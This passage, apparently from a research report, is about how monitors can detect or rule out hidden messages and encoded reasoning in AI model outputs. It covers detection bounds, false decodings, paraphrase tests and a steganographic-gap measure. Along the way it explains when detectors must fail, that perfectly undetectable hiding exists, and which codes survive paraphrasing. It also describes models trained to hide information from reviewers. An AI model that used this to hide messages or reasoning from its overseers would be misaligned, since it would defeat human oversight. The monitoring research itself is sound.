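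Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used relative entropy to find the limits of any possible detector. Let ε be the relative entropy, in bits, between clean texts and texts with a message. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of messages that the detector misses, then

α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε

For example, if ε is 0.1 bits and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, no detector can catch more than about 10 per cent of hidden messages. If the detector allows no false positives, the formula simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−ε). At 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token text has an ε of 0.72 bits, so such a detector must miss at least 61 per cent of messages. With 500 tokens, the minimum falls to 0.7 per cent.

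Cachin defines *D* as an average over clean texts, while the rule for the number of tokens uses an average over texts with a message. The two versions differ somewhat for the emails (0.116 and 0.154 nats) but are almost equal when the deviation is small.

### The square-root law

A sender who knows this could use a weaker signal in a longer text. Suppose the cover is 10,000 random ones and zeros. The number of ones will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, the standard deviation. If hiding a message alters 1,000 of the digits, and an altered digit is a one 60 per cent of the time, the message adds 100 ones on average. A monitor could easily attribute that difference of two standard deviations to chance.

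If the sender again alters a tenth of the digits, but in a million-digit cover, the message adds 10,000 ones. The standard deviation grows only to 500, so the excess is now 20 standard deviations and detection is practically certain. To stay at two standard deviations, the sender can alter only 10,000 digits. A cover 100 times longer therefore allows only ten times as many safe alterations.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version of the square-root law for a cover of *n* independent random bits and a message that affects *m* of them. As *n* grows, a nearly perfect detector exists if *m* grows faster than √*n*, but every detector becomes nearly useless if *m* grows more slowly.

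The theorem requires that the message affects each bit independently and that affected bits have a different frequency from the rest. The sender and reader also need a secret key whose length is at least proportional to the message's. Ker calls independent bits an unrealistic model of a picture, and they are no more realistic for language. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for a Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before, though the alterations must still be independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports supporting experiments with three real hiding methods, and *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes the law as both a set of theorems and an empirical observation.

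Ker reports that the law also holds, under mild conditions, for a message spread over many separate covers. A sender who hides a fixed share of data in every email therefore becomes easier to detect as the monitor's archive grows, provided that the monitor tests the emails together and has a good null model.

But the law does not always hold. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because capacity grows in direct proportion to length in some other models of steganography. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender can break the law because it can change the cover directly (it has "write access"). A language model has this access to every word because it writes the text itself.

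### Messages that no inspection of the text can find

If texts with a message have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, ε is zero and, by Cachin's bound, any detector must flag both at the same rate. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure and proves that some exist. Their capacity grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the square-root law does not limit them.

Whether anyone could build one in practice depends on how well the sender knows the cover's distribution. Nobody knows that distribution exactly for photographs, and perfect security is unlikely for complex digital media, according to the paper on Markov covers. But for text from a language model, a program that runs the model can read the probability of every token. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) showed that a watermark can be practically impossible to detect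 without its key, even for someone who can send the model any prompts. Their proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A monitor who inspects only the text therefore cannot rule out every hidden message. Anwar and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for examining instead what a suspected reader does with the text.

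However, perfect security is always relative to a null model. Cachin points out that an encrypted message looks exactly like random digits, so it would be perfectly secure among prisoners who normally sent each other random digits, though no warden would allow that. Similarly, a text that perfectly matches a model's usual distribution could still fail a check against the recorded seed.

### What current models manage

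Even if a perfect method exists, a model may not be able to carry it out unaided. Two evaluations presented at conferences in 2026, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* and Karpov's *NEST*, found that the models they tested could hide short sequences at best and rarely hid useful reasoning. In June 2026, *Now You (Still) See Me* reported that models trained specifically to hide information could carry 32 hidden bits per response about half the time, which is about 15 bits by Roger and Greenblatt's formula.

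Those 15 bits are far fewer than the hundreds that the entropy of a typical answer allows, but they could still pick out one of about 30,000 prearranged instructions. Results like these show only what particular models did under particular conditions. A later model may do better, so a monitor should not treat these results as an upper limit.

### Finding information in noise

A monitor that tries to measure how much information a set of outputs actually carries can get a badly wrong answer, because the usual estimate is above zero even for pure noise.

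Suppose the company's assistant uses 50 different opening phrases, and the monitor suspects that they reveal which of 20 levels the company's stock has reached. The monitor counts how often each phrase occurs at each stock level in 1,000 emails and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. If all phrases and stock levels are equally common, this naive estimate will be around 0.78 bits per email even when the phrases have nothing to do with the stock, which adds up to an apparent leak of 780 bits over the 1,000 emails.

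The error is easiest to see with very few emails. If the monitor had only 20, one for each stock level, every level would have exactly one phrase, so the stock level would seem to determine the phrase completely. More emails reduce the error but do not remove it, because random counts are almost never perfectly even and the formula counts any unevenness as information.

An approximate formula for the error follows from results in *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022). With *R* signals, *C* states and *N* samples, the naive entropy of the signals is too low by about (*R* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2) bits, or 0.035 in the example. The entropy that remains once the state is known has a larger error, because the monitor must estimate a separate distribution for each state from only *N*/*C* samples. That makes it *C* times as large, or 0.707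 bits. Mutual information is the first entropy minus the second, so it is too high by about

(*R* − 1)(*C* − 1)/(2*N* ln 2)

which is 49 × 19/1,386, or 0.67 bits, somewhat less than the true error.

In *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, Treves and Panzeri studied this problem for recordings of brain cells, where experiments are short and samples scarce. Language model researchers face it too, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of correction.

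Subtracting the expected error works only if there are enough samples. The table in the example has 50 × 20 = 1,000 cells, so the monitor has just one email per cell, and the formula removes only 0.67 of the 0.78 bits. With even fewer samples, the formula breaks down. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of small neural networks, it produced corrected values as low as −3.17 bits, although mutual information can never be negative. Several more sophisticated corrections in the study also failed on sparse data, but without such an obvious sign of error.

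### The shuffle correction

A more direct method is to measure how large the estimate is when there is no information. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* uses this method on recordings of brain cells. The researchers shuffled the labels on their data 100 times, as in a permutation test, and subtracted the average mutual information of the shuffled data from the original estimate. They counted a result as significant only if the original estimate was higher than all 100 shuffled values.

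The monitor can shuffle the stock levels among the 1,000 emails in the same way. Suppose the original estimate is 0.80 bits, and the estimates from shuffled data average 0.78 bits and range from 0.70 to 0.86. Subtracting the average leaves a corrected estimate of 0.02 bits. The original estimate is also well inside the shuffled range, so the monitor has found no evidence of a leak.

Larger samples shrink the error. *Information and Protein Interfaces* applied the method to contacts between protein molecules. The information measured after shuffling started high and fell towards zero as the sample grew. The corrected value was stable by about 8,400 contacts, out of more than 156,000.

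The correction can also remove too much. If the stock level does influence the phrase, each level uses only some of the 50 phrases. Shuffling spreads all the phrases over all the levels, which fills more cells of the table and makes the error larger than in the real data. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP* found in a simulation that subtracting the shuffled value led to a severe underestimate. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found that the method worked well with enough samples, and that the small remaining error was mostly downward.

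A monitor can still use the permutation test to tell whether there is any leak, but the corrected figure for the leak's size may be too low.

### The codes in the Al Jazeera broadcasts

Calculations of capacity played a part in an expensive false alarm about hidden messages. In December 2003 the US government raised its terror alert level to orange, and airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights. NBC News' *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, published in June 2005, reported that this happened because CIA analysts thought they had found secret al-Qaeda messages in the headlines that moved across the bottom of the screen on Al Jazeera, the Arabic-language news channel. Senior officials told NBC that the analysis was completely wrong.

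According to Younge, in *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages*, the analysts believed that the supposed messages gave dates, flight numbers and the coordinates of targets. The targets included the White House, the Space Needle in Seattle and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists, Steganography, and False Alarms*, observed that anyone who searches enough noise will find a signal in it by chance.

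The journalist Aram Roston found that Dennis Montgomery, a contractor, had convinced the US military that Al Jazeera was broadcasting secret messages, which he said his software could decode (*The Man Who Conned the Pentagon*, Democracy Now!, 2009). *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (Daub, 2014), a PBS NewsHour article based on a book by the reporter James Risen, reports that French officials demanded access to the software and gave it to a team of engineers. The engineers concluded that the claims were an elaborate hoax, because an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to contain the messages. Montgomery still maintained that his software had been useful, but said he could not give details because the work was secret.

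Daub reports the engineers' conclusion but not their calculation, and the conclusion cannot hold for every possible code. A flight number with two letters and four digits takes about 23 bits, a day of the year 8.5 bits, and coordinates accurate to about 100 metres another 36, for a total of about 67 bits. A standard European television picture of the time had 720 × 576 pixels, or more than 400,000, so at one bit per pixel the message would have fit easily. But a viewer would have had to recover it after compression and transmission, which blur fine detail, so each symbol would have needed many pixels. The engineers had Montgomery's software, and their conclusion presumably concerned the kind of code he claimed it could read.

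A capacity check is most useful against a definite claim like this one. It requires only the carrier and a description of the code, not knowledge of who sent the message or why. Even if the picture had contained enough pixels, that would not have been evidence for Montgomery, since almost any picture has room for 67 bits. The officials who acted on his messages had a decoded text with real flight numbers in it, which seemed much more convincing than spare capacity.

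## Does a readable decoding prove that there was a message?

The flight numbers in the Al Jazeera messages proved little, because a flexible enough decoder can turn any text into a readable message.

Suppose an AI assistant writes five sentences whose first letters are T, A, I, W and T. A monitor suspects a cipher that moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its own secret number of places, starting again at A after Z. With the numbers 8, 17, 0, 5 and 11, the letters become BRIBE. With 25, 0, 3, 4 and 10, they become SALAD. The monitor can get any five-letter word by choosing the right numbers, so the result depends entirely on that choice. If every letter had to move by the same number of places, there would be only 25 possible results, and a word among them would be surprising.

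### Shannon's unicity distance

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long an enciphered text must be before it is likely to have only one readable solution. He called this length the unicity distance. It depends on the number of possible keys (the secret settings of the cipher) and on how predictable the language is.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. The key is a table of 26 replacements, and there are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) such tables. If all are equally likely, the entropy of the key is log₂ 26!, or 88.4 bits.

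A letter carries 4.7 bits if all 26 are equally likely, but English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter because spelling, grammar and sense rule out most sequences. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy. A random string of *n* letters therefore has a chance of roughly 2^(−3.2*n*) of being readable English. Someone who tries every key should expect about 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*) of them to give readable text by accident. That number falls to one when

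*n* = key entropy / redundancy per letter = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

Each extra letter then divides the expected number of accidental solutions by about nine. In practice, a text of 30 letters nearly always has only one solution, while you can usually find several easily for a text of 20 letters.

Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, gives the same calculation and warns that the formula is inexact for very short texts. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, uses a higher redundancy of 3.53 bits, which gives a unicity distance of 25 letters. Because such estimates are rough, he suggests accepting a solution only if the text is at least 50 per cent longer than this distance.

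The formula also assumes ordinary language. *Dual cryptograms* (McIlroy, 2003) contains two passages of 129 letters that both solve the same substitution cipher. They include phrases such as "Fool red-coped gent", which few readers would accept as normal English. Accepting such phrases means assuming a lower redundancy. If it fell to 1.6 bits per letter, the unicity distance would double to about 55 letters.

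Shannon's calculation starts from a text known to be in cipher. A monitor usually doesn't know whether there is a message, or what kind of cipher to look for. The arithmetic still applies, because each key is another test that might succeed by chance, and each additional kind of cipher adds more keys.

### The hidden authors of Shakespeare

From about 1850, many people searched Shakespeare's plays for secret messages naming someone else as the author, usually the philosopher Francis Bacon. *How to Make Anything Signify Anything* (Sherman, 2010) describes how the American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman started out on one of these projects, assisting the former schoolteacher Elizabeth Wells Gallup. William later led the team that broke Japan's Purple cipher. In 1957 the couple published *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*, which judged the claims by the standards of professional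 codebreaking.

They required a solution to make sense and to be grammatical in its supposed language. It did not have to be true, since people can encipher lies. The key had to be unambiguous, and anyone who knew the rules had to be able to apply them precisely and without exceptions. Two people working independently should then get the same message.

In 1938, the economist Wallace Cunningham sent a publisher a book about stories he said were hidden in Shakespeare's plays. The publisher asked William Friedman for an opinion. According to Time's *Scrambled Ciphers & Bacon*, Friedman used Cunningham's own method to extract a message that began "Dear Reader, Theodore Roosevelt is the true author of this play". In the rest of the message, Bacon confessed to stealing the play from Roosevelt. The message was readable and grammatical, but the rules were so loose that a decoder could use them to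 produce any message he wanted. An earlier theorist, the politician Ignatius Donnelly, had found a message denying that Shakespeare wrote the plays, and another scholar soon used Donnelly's methods to find one saying that he did.

Gallup's method looked stricter. It used a real cipher of Bacon's, in which five printed letters, each in one of two typefaces, stand for one hidden letter. But printing in Shakespeare's time was haphazard, so Gallup had to judge which typeface each letter was in. Five letters in two typefaces can form 32 patterns, or 5 bits, while English needs about 1.5 bits per letter. If a reader can freely choose the typeface of more than about 3.5 of every five letters, almost any book will contain a readable message. The Friedmans thought that Gallup had a limited choice at each step, and that this explained why her messages rambled and made some sense but had no real mind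 behind them.

Some hidden messages do meet the Friedmans' criteria. *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* applies those criteria to *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a book from 1499. The reader takes the decorated capitals that open its 38 chapters in order, a rule that leaves nothing to decide. The letters spell a Latin sentence that means Brother Francesco Colonna was madly in love with Polia.

The calculation on the same page multiplies the frequencies of the individual letters and gets astronomical odds against this sentence. But any readable Latin sentence would have seemed just as remarkable, so the calculation should give the odds of getting any one of them. Shapiro found the same mistake in every probability calculation he saw from people with unsound decodings.

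### Counting the cost of a decoder

The Friedmans' criteria amount to a comparison in bits. Picking one decoder from *N* possible ones takes log₂ *N* bits, and every exception to its rules takes more. A readable decoding is evidence of a message only if its redundancy, also measured in bits, exceeds that total.

Shapiro discusses *Contramours*, a sixteenth-century French dialogue published under a pseudonym. Scholars identified the author from a 14-line poem at the front, in which the first letters of the lines spell THOMAS SEBILLET. Shapiro supposes that there were five such poems, and that a name spelled by the last letters of the lines would also have counted, which makes ten places to look. Some letters begin lines more often than others, so the redundancy may be only 2.5 bits per letter, or 35 bits for fourteen letters. Subtracting log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the ten places leaves about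 32 bits. The chance of finding a readable text by accident in any of the ten places is therefore around one in three billion.

Suppose that the reader may take any of the first ten letters in each line. A single poem then allows 10¹⁴ combinations, and specifying one takes 46.5 bits, but the 14 letters still account for only 35 bits. The reader should expect about 3,000 readable results from every poem, so finding THOMAS SEBILLET among them would be very weak evidence of a message.

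A decoding can be sound even with a few exceptions. If the poem had 16 lines and the reader skipped two, the reader could have chosen those two in 120 ways, which would use up 6.9 bits. Correcting one wrong letter would use up another 8.5 bits, because the error could be in any of 14 places and the right letter could be any of 25. After both, Sebillet's acrostic would still have about 16 bits left.

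A decoding of a longer text can be credible even if it has more errors and allowed more freedom in choosing the key. The Zodiac Killer, an American murderer, sent a 340-character cipher that went unsolved for about 50 years. The accepted solution contains spelling mistakes and poor grammar, but choosing a letter for each of the cipher's 63 symbols takes at most 296 bits of information, while 340 letters of normal English have about 1,090 bits of redundancy. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, reports that many people tested this solution and got similar results, and that the FBI confirmed it.

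The bits to spare must also outweigh a low base rate. If one text in a million contains a message of the suspected kind, a decoding needs 20 bits to spare to make a message as likely as not. The Sebillet acrostic with both exceptions has fewer than 20, but it also needs fewer, because poets hide their names in poems much more often than one time in a million.

Even a decoding that passes does not show that the model meant to send the message. The model may have recited a poem from its training data in which the poet hid their name as an acrostic, or a user may have asked for an acrostic.

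### When each strange word has its own meaning

Someone who suspects encoded reasoning might suppose that each odd word in a trace stands for an ordinary one, rather than look for hidden letters. For example, "vantage" might mean "reward" and "disclaim" might mean "lie". Láng warns that this kind of decoding works "too easily", because someone who chooses the meanings carefully can turn the same symbols into a prayer or a string of profanities.

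If each word could have any of 1,000 meanings, each entry in the monitor's dictionary takes about 10 bits to specify. An odd word that appears only once adds no evidence of a message, because the monitor chose its meaning to suit that one sentence. When the word appears again, the monitor has already fixed its meaning and can test the decoding by checking whether the new sentence makes sense.

The Rohonc Codex, a manuscript in an unknown script, shows how such a dictionary can become credible. Two Hungarian researchers, Gábor Tokai and Levente Király, proposed that its symbols stand for words. According to Láng, the vocabulary they derived from one part of the book made other parts readable, and those passages matched the Gospels in details such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Confirming the dictionary took far more work than checking a simple cipher because it still has awkward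 exceptions, including one combination of symbols that can mean "we", "man" or "you".

### Files that expose a wrong password

Some hiding programs leave a check in the file that does not depend on anyone's judgment of readability. Provos and Honeyman relied on such checks when they tried to guess the passwords of suspicious images from eBay.

JPHide encrypts a few numbers taken from the picture with the user's password and stores part of the result in the file. In the older of its two versions, this part is 40 bits long. To test a guessed password, a program repeats the calculation and compares the result with the stored bits. A wrong password will match by chance about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Choosing a word from a dictionary of 577,000 accounts for only about 19 of the 40 bits, so a match would still be very strong evidence of a message. Even if someone tried the whole dictionary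 on all 15,000 images that Stegdetect had flagged for JPHide, the expected number of false matches would be less than 0.01.

OutGuess stores only 32 bits at the start of the message. Sixteen are an arbitrary number, which cannot be used to detect a wrong password, and the other 16 give the message's length. Provos and Honeyman could check whether the length was possible and whether the next 512 bytes looked as random as encrypted data should. If these checks together rejected 999 of every 1,000 wrong passwords, the dictionary would still leave about 577 candidates for an image with no hidden message. With a large dictionary, the researchers did get candidate passwords for every image.

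A supposed code in a model's text normally has no stored check, so the redundancy of the decoded message has to serve as the check. If a decoder has more freedom than the message has redundancy, it will behave like the attack on OutGuess and find something in every text.

### Asking a model to decode its own words

A monitor might ask a model to explain a strange passage that it wrote. In one published transcript, a user gave o3 the words "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and told it to keep thinking until it found their meaning. The words were typical of the odd passages in o3's reasoning traces.

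The model first converted the length of each word into a letter, with H for eight letters and F for six. It miscounted "purposely" while doing this, and got "HFIJGHFH". It then replaced each word with a synonym, such as "soak" for "marinade" and "deny" for "disclaim", and tried to rearrange the initials into "misnamed", but none of them was an *n*. It considered that the phrase might have no hidden meaning, then repeated a 14-word version of it 14 times in a row. After that, it shifted each initial of the original phrase four places along the alphabet and got "qtmsztqh".

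o3 came close to finding "misnamed", but even finding it would have been no evidence of a code. If each of the eight words has four usable synonyms, the search has 16 bits of freedom in choosing them and about 15 more in rearranging the eight letters. Using Shapiro's rough figure of 10,000 eight-letter English words, finding one of them accounts for only about 24 of those 31 bits. A thorough search should therefore turn up around a hundred ways to make a word.

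The user took o3's failure to explain the words as a sign that they had no function. This is weak evidence, because a model may use a pattern in its trace without being able to explain it on request, much as people follow grammar rules they cannot state. The repetition is somewhat stronger evidence that the words had no function, since writing the same words 14 times would be a very inefficient way to reason.

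A model can still be useful for suggesting decodings because it can try many ideas quickly, but trying more ideas also produces more accidental successes. A monitor who sees only the final answer does not know how many attempts the model made, and a model told to continue until something works will probably make many. The monitor should keep the whole transcript and treat any decoding in it as a guess to test on other text.

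### Testing the decoder on the other half

To make that test, the monitor can hold back half of the material, as with the acrostics. After working out a decoder from the first half, they write down the complete rule, including the dictionary and all exceptions, and apply it unchanged to the second half. Láng likewise notes that anyone can confirm a genuine solution to a simple cipher by using the key on another part of the text.

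The monitor can try many decoders on the first half, but it tests only one on the second, so the second result needs no correction for the number tried. At 2.5 bits per letter, eight readable letters would explain 20 bits, which means they had about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident. The test needs enough text for both halves, and it will miss a code whose key changes halfway through.

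The monitor should also apply the decoder to decoys, similar texts that should not contain the message. If the monitor mixes the second half with 99 decoys, someone who doesn't know which is which can rank the decoded texts by how much sense they make. If the decoder has found nothing real, the second half has a 1 per cent chance of coming first. Decoys from the same model may also contain a habitual code, while decoys from another model may differ from the second half only in style.

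Decoys are essential when a language model does the decoding. A model told to translate secret messages may well produce fluent sentences from any input, so a readable decoding of the second half alone would prove little. The monitor should keep the model's instructions fixed, along with the dictionary, and present the decoys exactly as it presents the real outputs.

Drosnin, who wrote *The Bible Code*, promised to take his critics seriously if they could find assassinations foretold in *Moby Dick*. McKay and his colleagues soon found several, including those of Abraham Lincoln and Indira Gandhi.

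The literary scholar R. H. Winnick believed that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Henry Wriothesley, in the *Sonnets*, where three of more than 2,100 lines contain all the letters of WRIOTHESLEY twice. Shapiro reports that Winnick tested the theory on decoys, sonnets by other poets, and found such lines about as often. Winnick kept his theory anyway, arguing that Shakespeare's three lines had special poetic significance.

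## Does anything behave differently because of the hidden content?

A monitor may fail to decode a hidden message, or may find one in text that contains none. But a message is only useful if it changes what its reader does, and a monitor can look for that change without knowing the code.

### Signalling without listening

An AI agent's messages can be closely tied to its actions and still have no effect on the agents that receive them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signalling, where messages are statistically related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They reviewed the ways researchers measured communication between AI agents and found that most detected only positive signalling.

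Pairs of agents learned to play a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions. Each agent's payoff depended on both choices, so each would have benefited from knowing what the other was about to do. After training, the symbols predicted the sender's next action, which made them look like announcements.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. These agents could not communicate, yet their symbols predicted their own actions about as well. In the smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without it. Even without scrambling, changing a symbol had practically no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the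 largest.

This happened because the agents used a single neural network to choose both the action and the symbol. The network learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and the symbols reflected that sorting even when the researchers did not train them. With separate networks for actions and symbols, the figure fell to 0.028.

The company's email assistant could easily produce a similar pattern. If it reads in the market news that prices are likely to rise, its emails might become slightly more formal. "Kind regards" would then predict price rises, but the correlation would be an artifact unless the supplier's assistant reacted to the phrase.

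### Changing the message

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The tester takes one situation, gives the receiver each possible message *m* in turn, and records the probability of each action *a*. The influence is

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log(*p*(*a*, *m*)/(*p*(*a*)*p*(*m*)))

where the sum covers all actions and messages. Here *p*(*a*, *m*) is the probability that the sender would choose *m*, multiplied by the probability that the receiver responds to *m* with *a*. This is the formula for mutual information, but the tester decides which message arrives instead of waiting to see what the sender does. The result is zero if the receiver acts the same way whatever the message.

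The tester has to do this separately for each situation and then average the results. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces its action, and the other always picks the best reply. If the best reply to each announcement is A in half the games and B in the other half, announcements and replies will look unrelated when all the games are pooled, even though the second agent relies on every announcement.

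A monitor could run the same kind of experiment on the emails, ideally with a copy of the supplier's assistant so that no real prices are affected. Suppose the monitor ends 100 of 200 emails, chosen at random, with "Kind regards" and the rest with "Best wishes". The copy raises its price after 30 of the first group and 12 of the second. If the sign-off had no effect, a permutation test would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000.

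This is much stronger evidence than the original six emails. Because the monitor chose the closings at random, they cannot depend on the length of the contract, the company's style guide or the market news. If the prices still differ, the closing line must be the cause, unless the result was luck.

Swapping one ordinary closing line for another is safer than deleting the line to see whether the supplier's assistant does worse. Lowe and colleagues warn against this kind of deletion test. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent may fail when its messages suddenly go blank, even if they never contained anything useful.

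The experiment still leaves one innocent explanation. The supplier's assistant may be responding to the ordinary meaning of "Kind regards", which might sound more accommodating to any reader. To rule that out, the monitor needs to know how an assistant with no secret arrangement responds.

### Rewording a model's own reasoning

In encoded reasoning, the model that writes the text also reads it. The corresponding experiment, a paraphrase test, rewords the trace to remove information held in its exact form and then measures whether performance drops.

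The most direct version would reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the new wording. When researchers at Anthropic explored this in 2025, they found that asking an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, without any rewording, reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 7 per cent. A drop after rewording could therefore come from the unfamiliar format, even if the trace hid nothing.

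Roger, who led the main experiment, avoided this by training models on the reworded traces. The researchers took 10,000 traces in which the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a math problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. They then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) on the original traces and another on the reworded ones. If the original wording contained useful hidden reasoning, the copy trained on it should solve more problems than the other copy.

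The two copies had very similar accuracy. The researchers also gave a rough upper limit on what they might have missed. If the rewording destroyed at least a fifth of any code, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. By comparison, having a trace at all raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The upper limit assumes that a model loses the benefit of a code in proportion to how much of it is destroyed, which need not be true.

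In control experiments, models did poorly when the researchers trained them on empty traces or trained them to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are, so the poor results with counting suggest that performance depended on the content of the traces and not only on their length.

For a weaker model, the researchers also deleted words at random from the training traces. Removing 5 per cent of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and removing 20 per cent reduced it a lot. The drop was about the same for original and reworded traces. This evidence is ambiguous, because missing words would disrupt ordinary reasoning as well as a fragile code.

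The two main copies could also have similar accuracy because the rewording left a code intact. If the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into plain sentences, the difference between the two kinds of list would survive in a new form. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling the paraphraser to standardise the style and by sampling its output at random. Mathematics problems are also an easy case, since a model has little reason to hide how it solves them.

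### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) describes how the company tested Claude Opus 4.6 and includes a section on ruling out encoded content in the model's reasoning traces. The traces looked readable, but Anthropic thought that models that are very capable, or trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), might start to put information in the syntax of their traces.

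Anthropic repeated the earlier procedure with 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long passages unchanged. It tested the two resulting models on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. Their scores were very similar. Anthropic concluded that humans can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its traces for mathematics.

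That conclusion is reasonable, but narrower than the section's title. The competition has only 30 questions a year, so a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The test was expensive, and Anthropic ran it on a version from before training ended. The company expected similar results from the final version, because most of the reinforcement learning was already done and encoded reasoning would probably develop gradually.

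In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had published such a test. The table of contents in Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on encoded reasoning. The February result is therefore evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 and may not hold for the more capable models Anthropic has released since.

### What a paraphrase test can miss

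Anwar and colleagues argue that neither result of a paraphrase test is easy to interpret. If the two trained models perform equally well, there may have been no code, the code may have survived the rewording, or the base model may have failed to learn a code that was useful to the original model. If the model trained on reworded traces does worse, the rewording may have removed a code, but it may also have removed legitimate reasoning or produced text that is harder to learn from.

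Researchers tested this with models that wrote summaries of loan applications. In the artificial data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries could not mention. The researchers trained models to hide the nationality in six ways, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. They also trained the models to use the hidden information, and the models then made the right decision every time.

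A mild paraphraser, based on Anthropic's instructions, fully removed only one of the six codes. More aggressive instructions removed much more from the formatting and wording, but also changed facts relevant to the decision in 16 per cent of the summaries the researchers checked. One reworded summary listed an applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses. A drop in accuracy caused by such a mistake would have nothing to do with a code.

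Neither set of instructions did much damage to the two codes hidden in the meaning, because a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning.

These experiments show that a paraphrase test can fail, but not how often it would in practice. The researchers deliberately taught their models simple, consistent codes, whereas a code that developed on its own during training might be messier and easier to destroy. A mathematical proof also leaves less choice about what to include than a loan summary does. Anthropic's results are still evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, at least for mathematics.

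### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that compares how much the same unaltered text helps two models. The receiver may have the code for the hidden content. What they call the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not have the code. If the text contains hidden information, it should help the receiver more than the sentinel.

An auditor first chooses a task with known answers, such as predicting whether the buyer will accept a higher price, and a way to score it. Let *U*(*Y* | *X*) be the best average score a reader can achieve in predicting the answer *Y* from the question *X* alone, and *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) the best it can achieve when it also sees the suspicious text *Z*. The usable information in the text, for that reader and that task, is the improvement:

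*I* = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the improvements of the two readers:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap, which is at most 1 if the text helps the receiver at all:

Δ/*I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(sentinel)/*I*(receiver)

Suppose the supplier's assistant predicts the buyer's answer correctly 50 per cent of the time without the closing line and 80 per cent of the time with it. An assistant with no secret arrangement improves from 50 to 60 per cent. The closing line raises the first assistant's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the second's by 10, so the gap is 20 points and the normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67. The 10 points that both assistants gain could come from the open meaning of "Kind regards", but that meaning alone would not explain the other 20.

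Subtracting each reader's score without the text matters because one reader may be better at the task to begin with. The method also needs no collection of clean traces, and it could reveal even a message that no statistical test of the text can find.

### How the gap behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested their measure on codes they had created. In one experiment, models tracked a series of coin flips to work out whether the coin ended on heads or tails. One model reasoned in ordinary words. The researchers trained another to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third to use "East" and "West" as well, giving it two codewords for each side of the coin. Each model then tried to answer immediately, using a reasoning trace written by itself or another model.

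| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

In the second row, the trace improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37, so the sentinel missed 29 per cent of the benefit. The sentinels in the second and third rows each lacked two codewords, but the gaps between receiver and sentinel were very different, so counting the codewords a reader doesn't know is a poor substitute for measuring its performance.

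The gap was also close to zero when the receiver and the sentinel were copies of the same model, even if both knew all four codewords. The definition requires this, but it means that if the sentinel has learned the code, the gap will disappear even though the code is still there. An auditor therefore needs some reason to think that the sentinel does not know the code, which is a milder form of the problem of finding clean traces.

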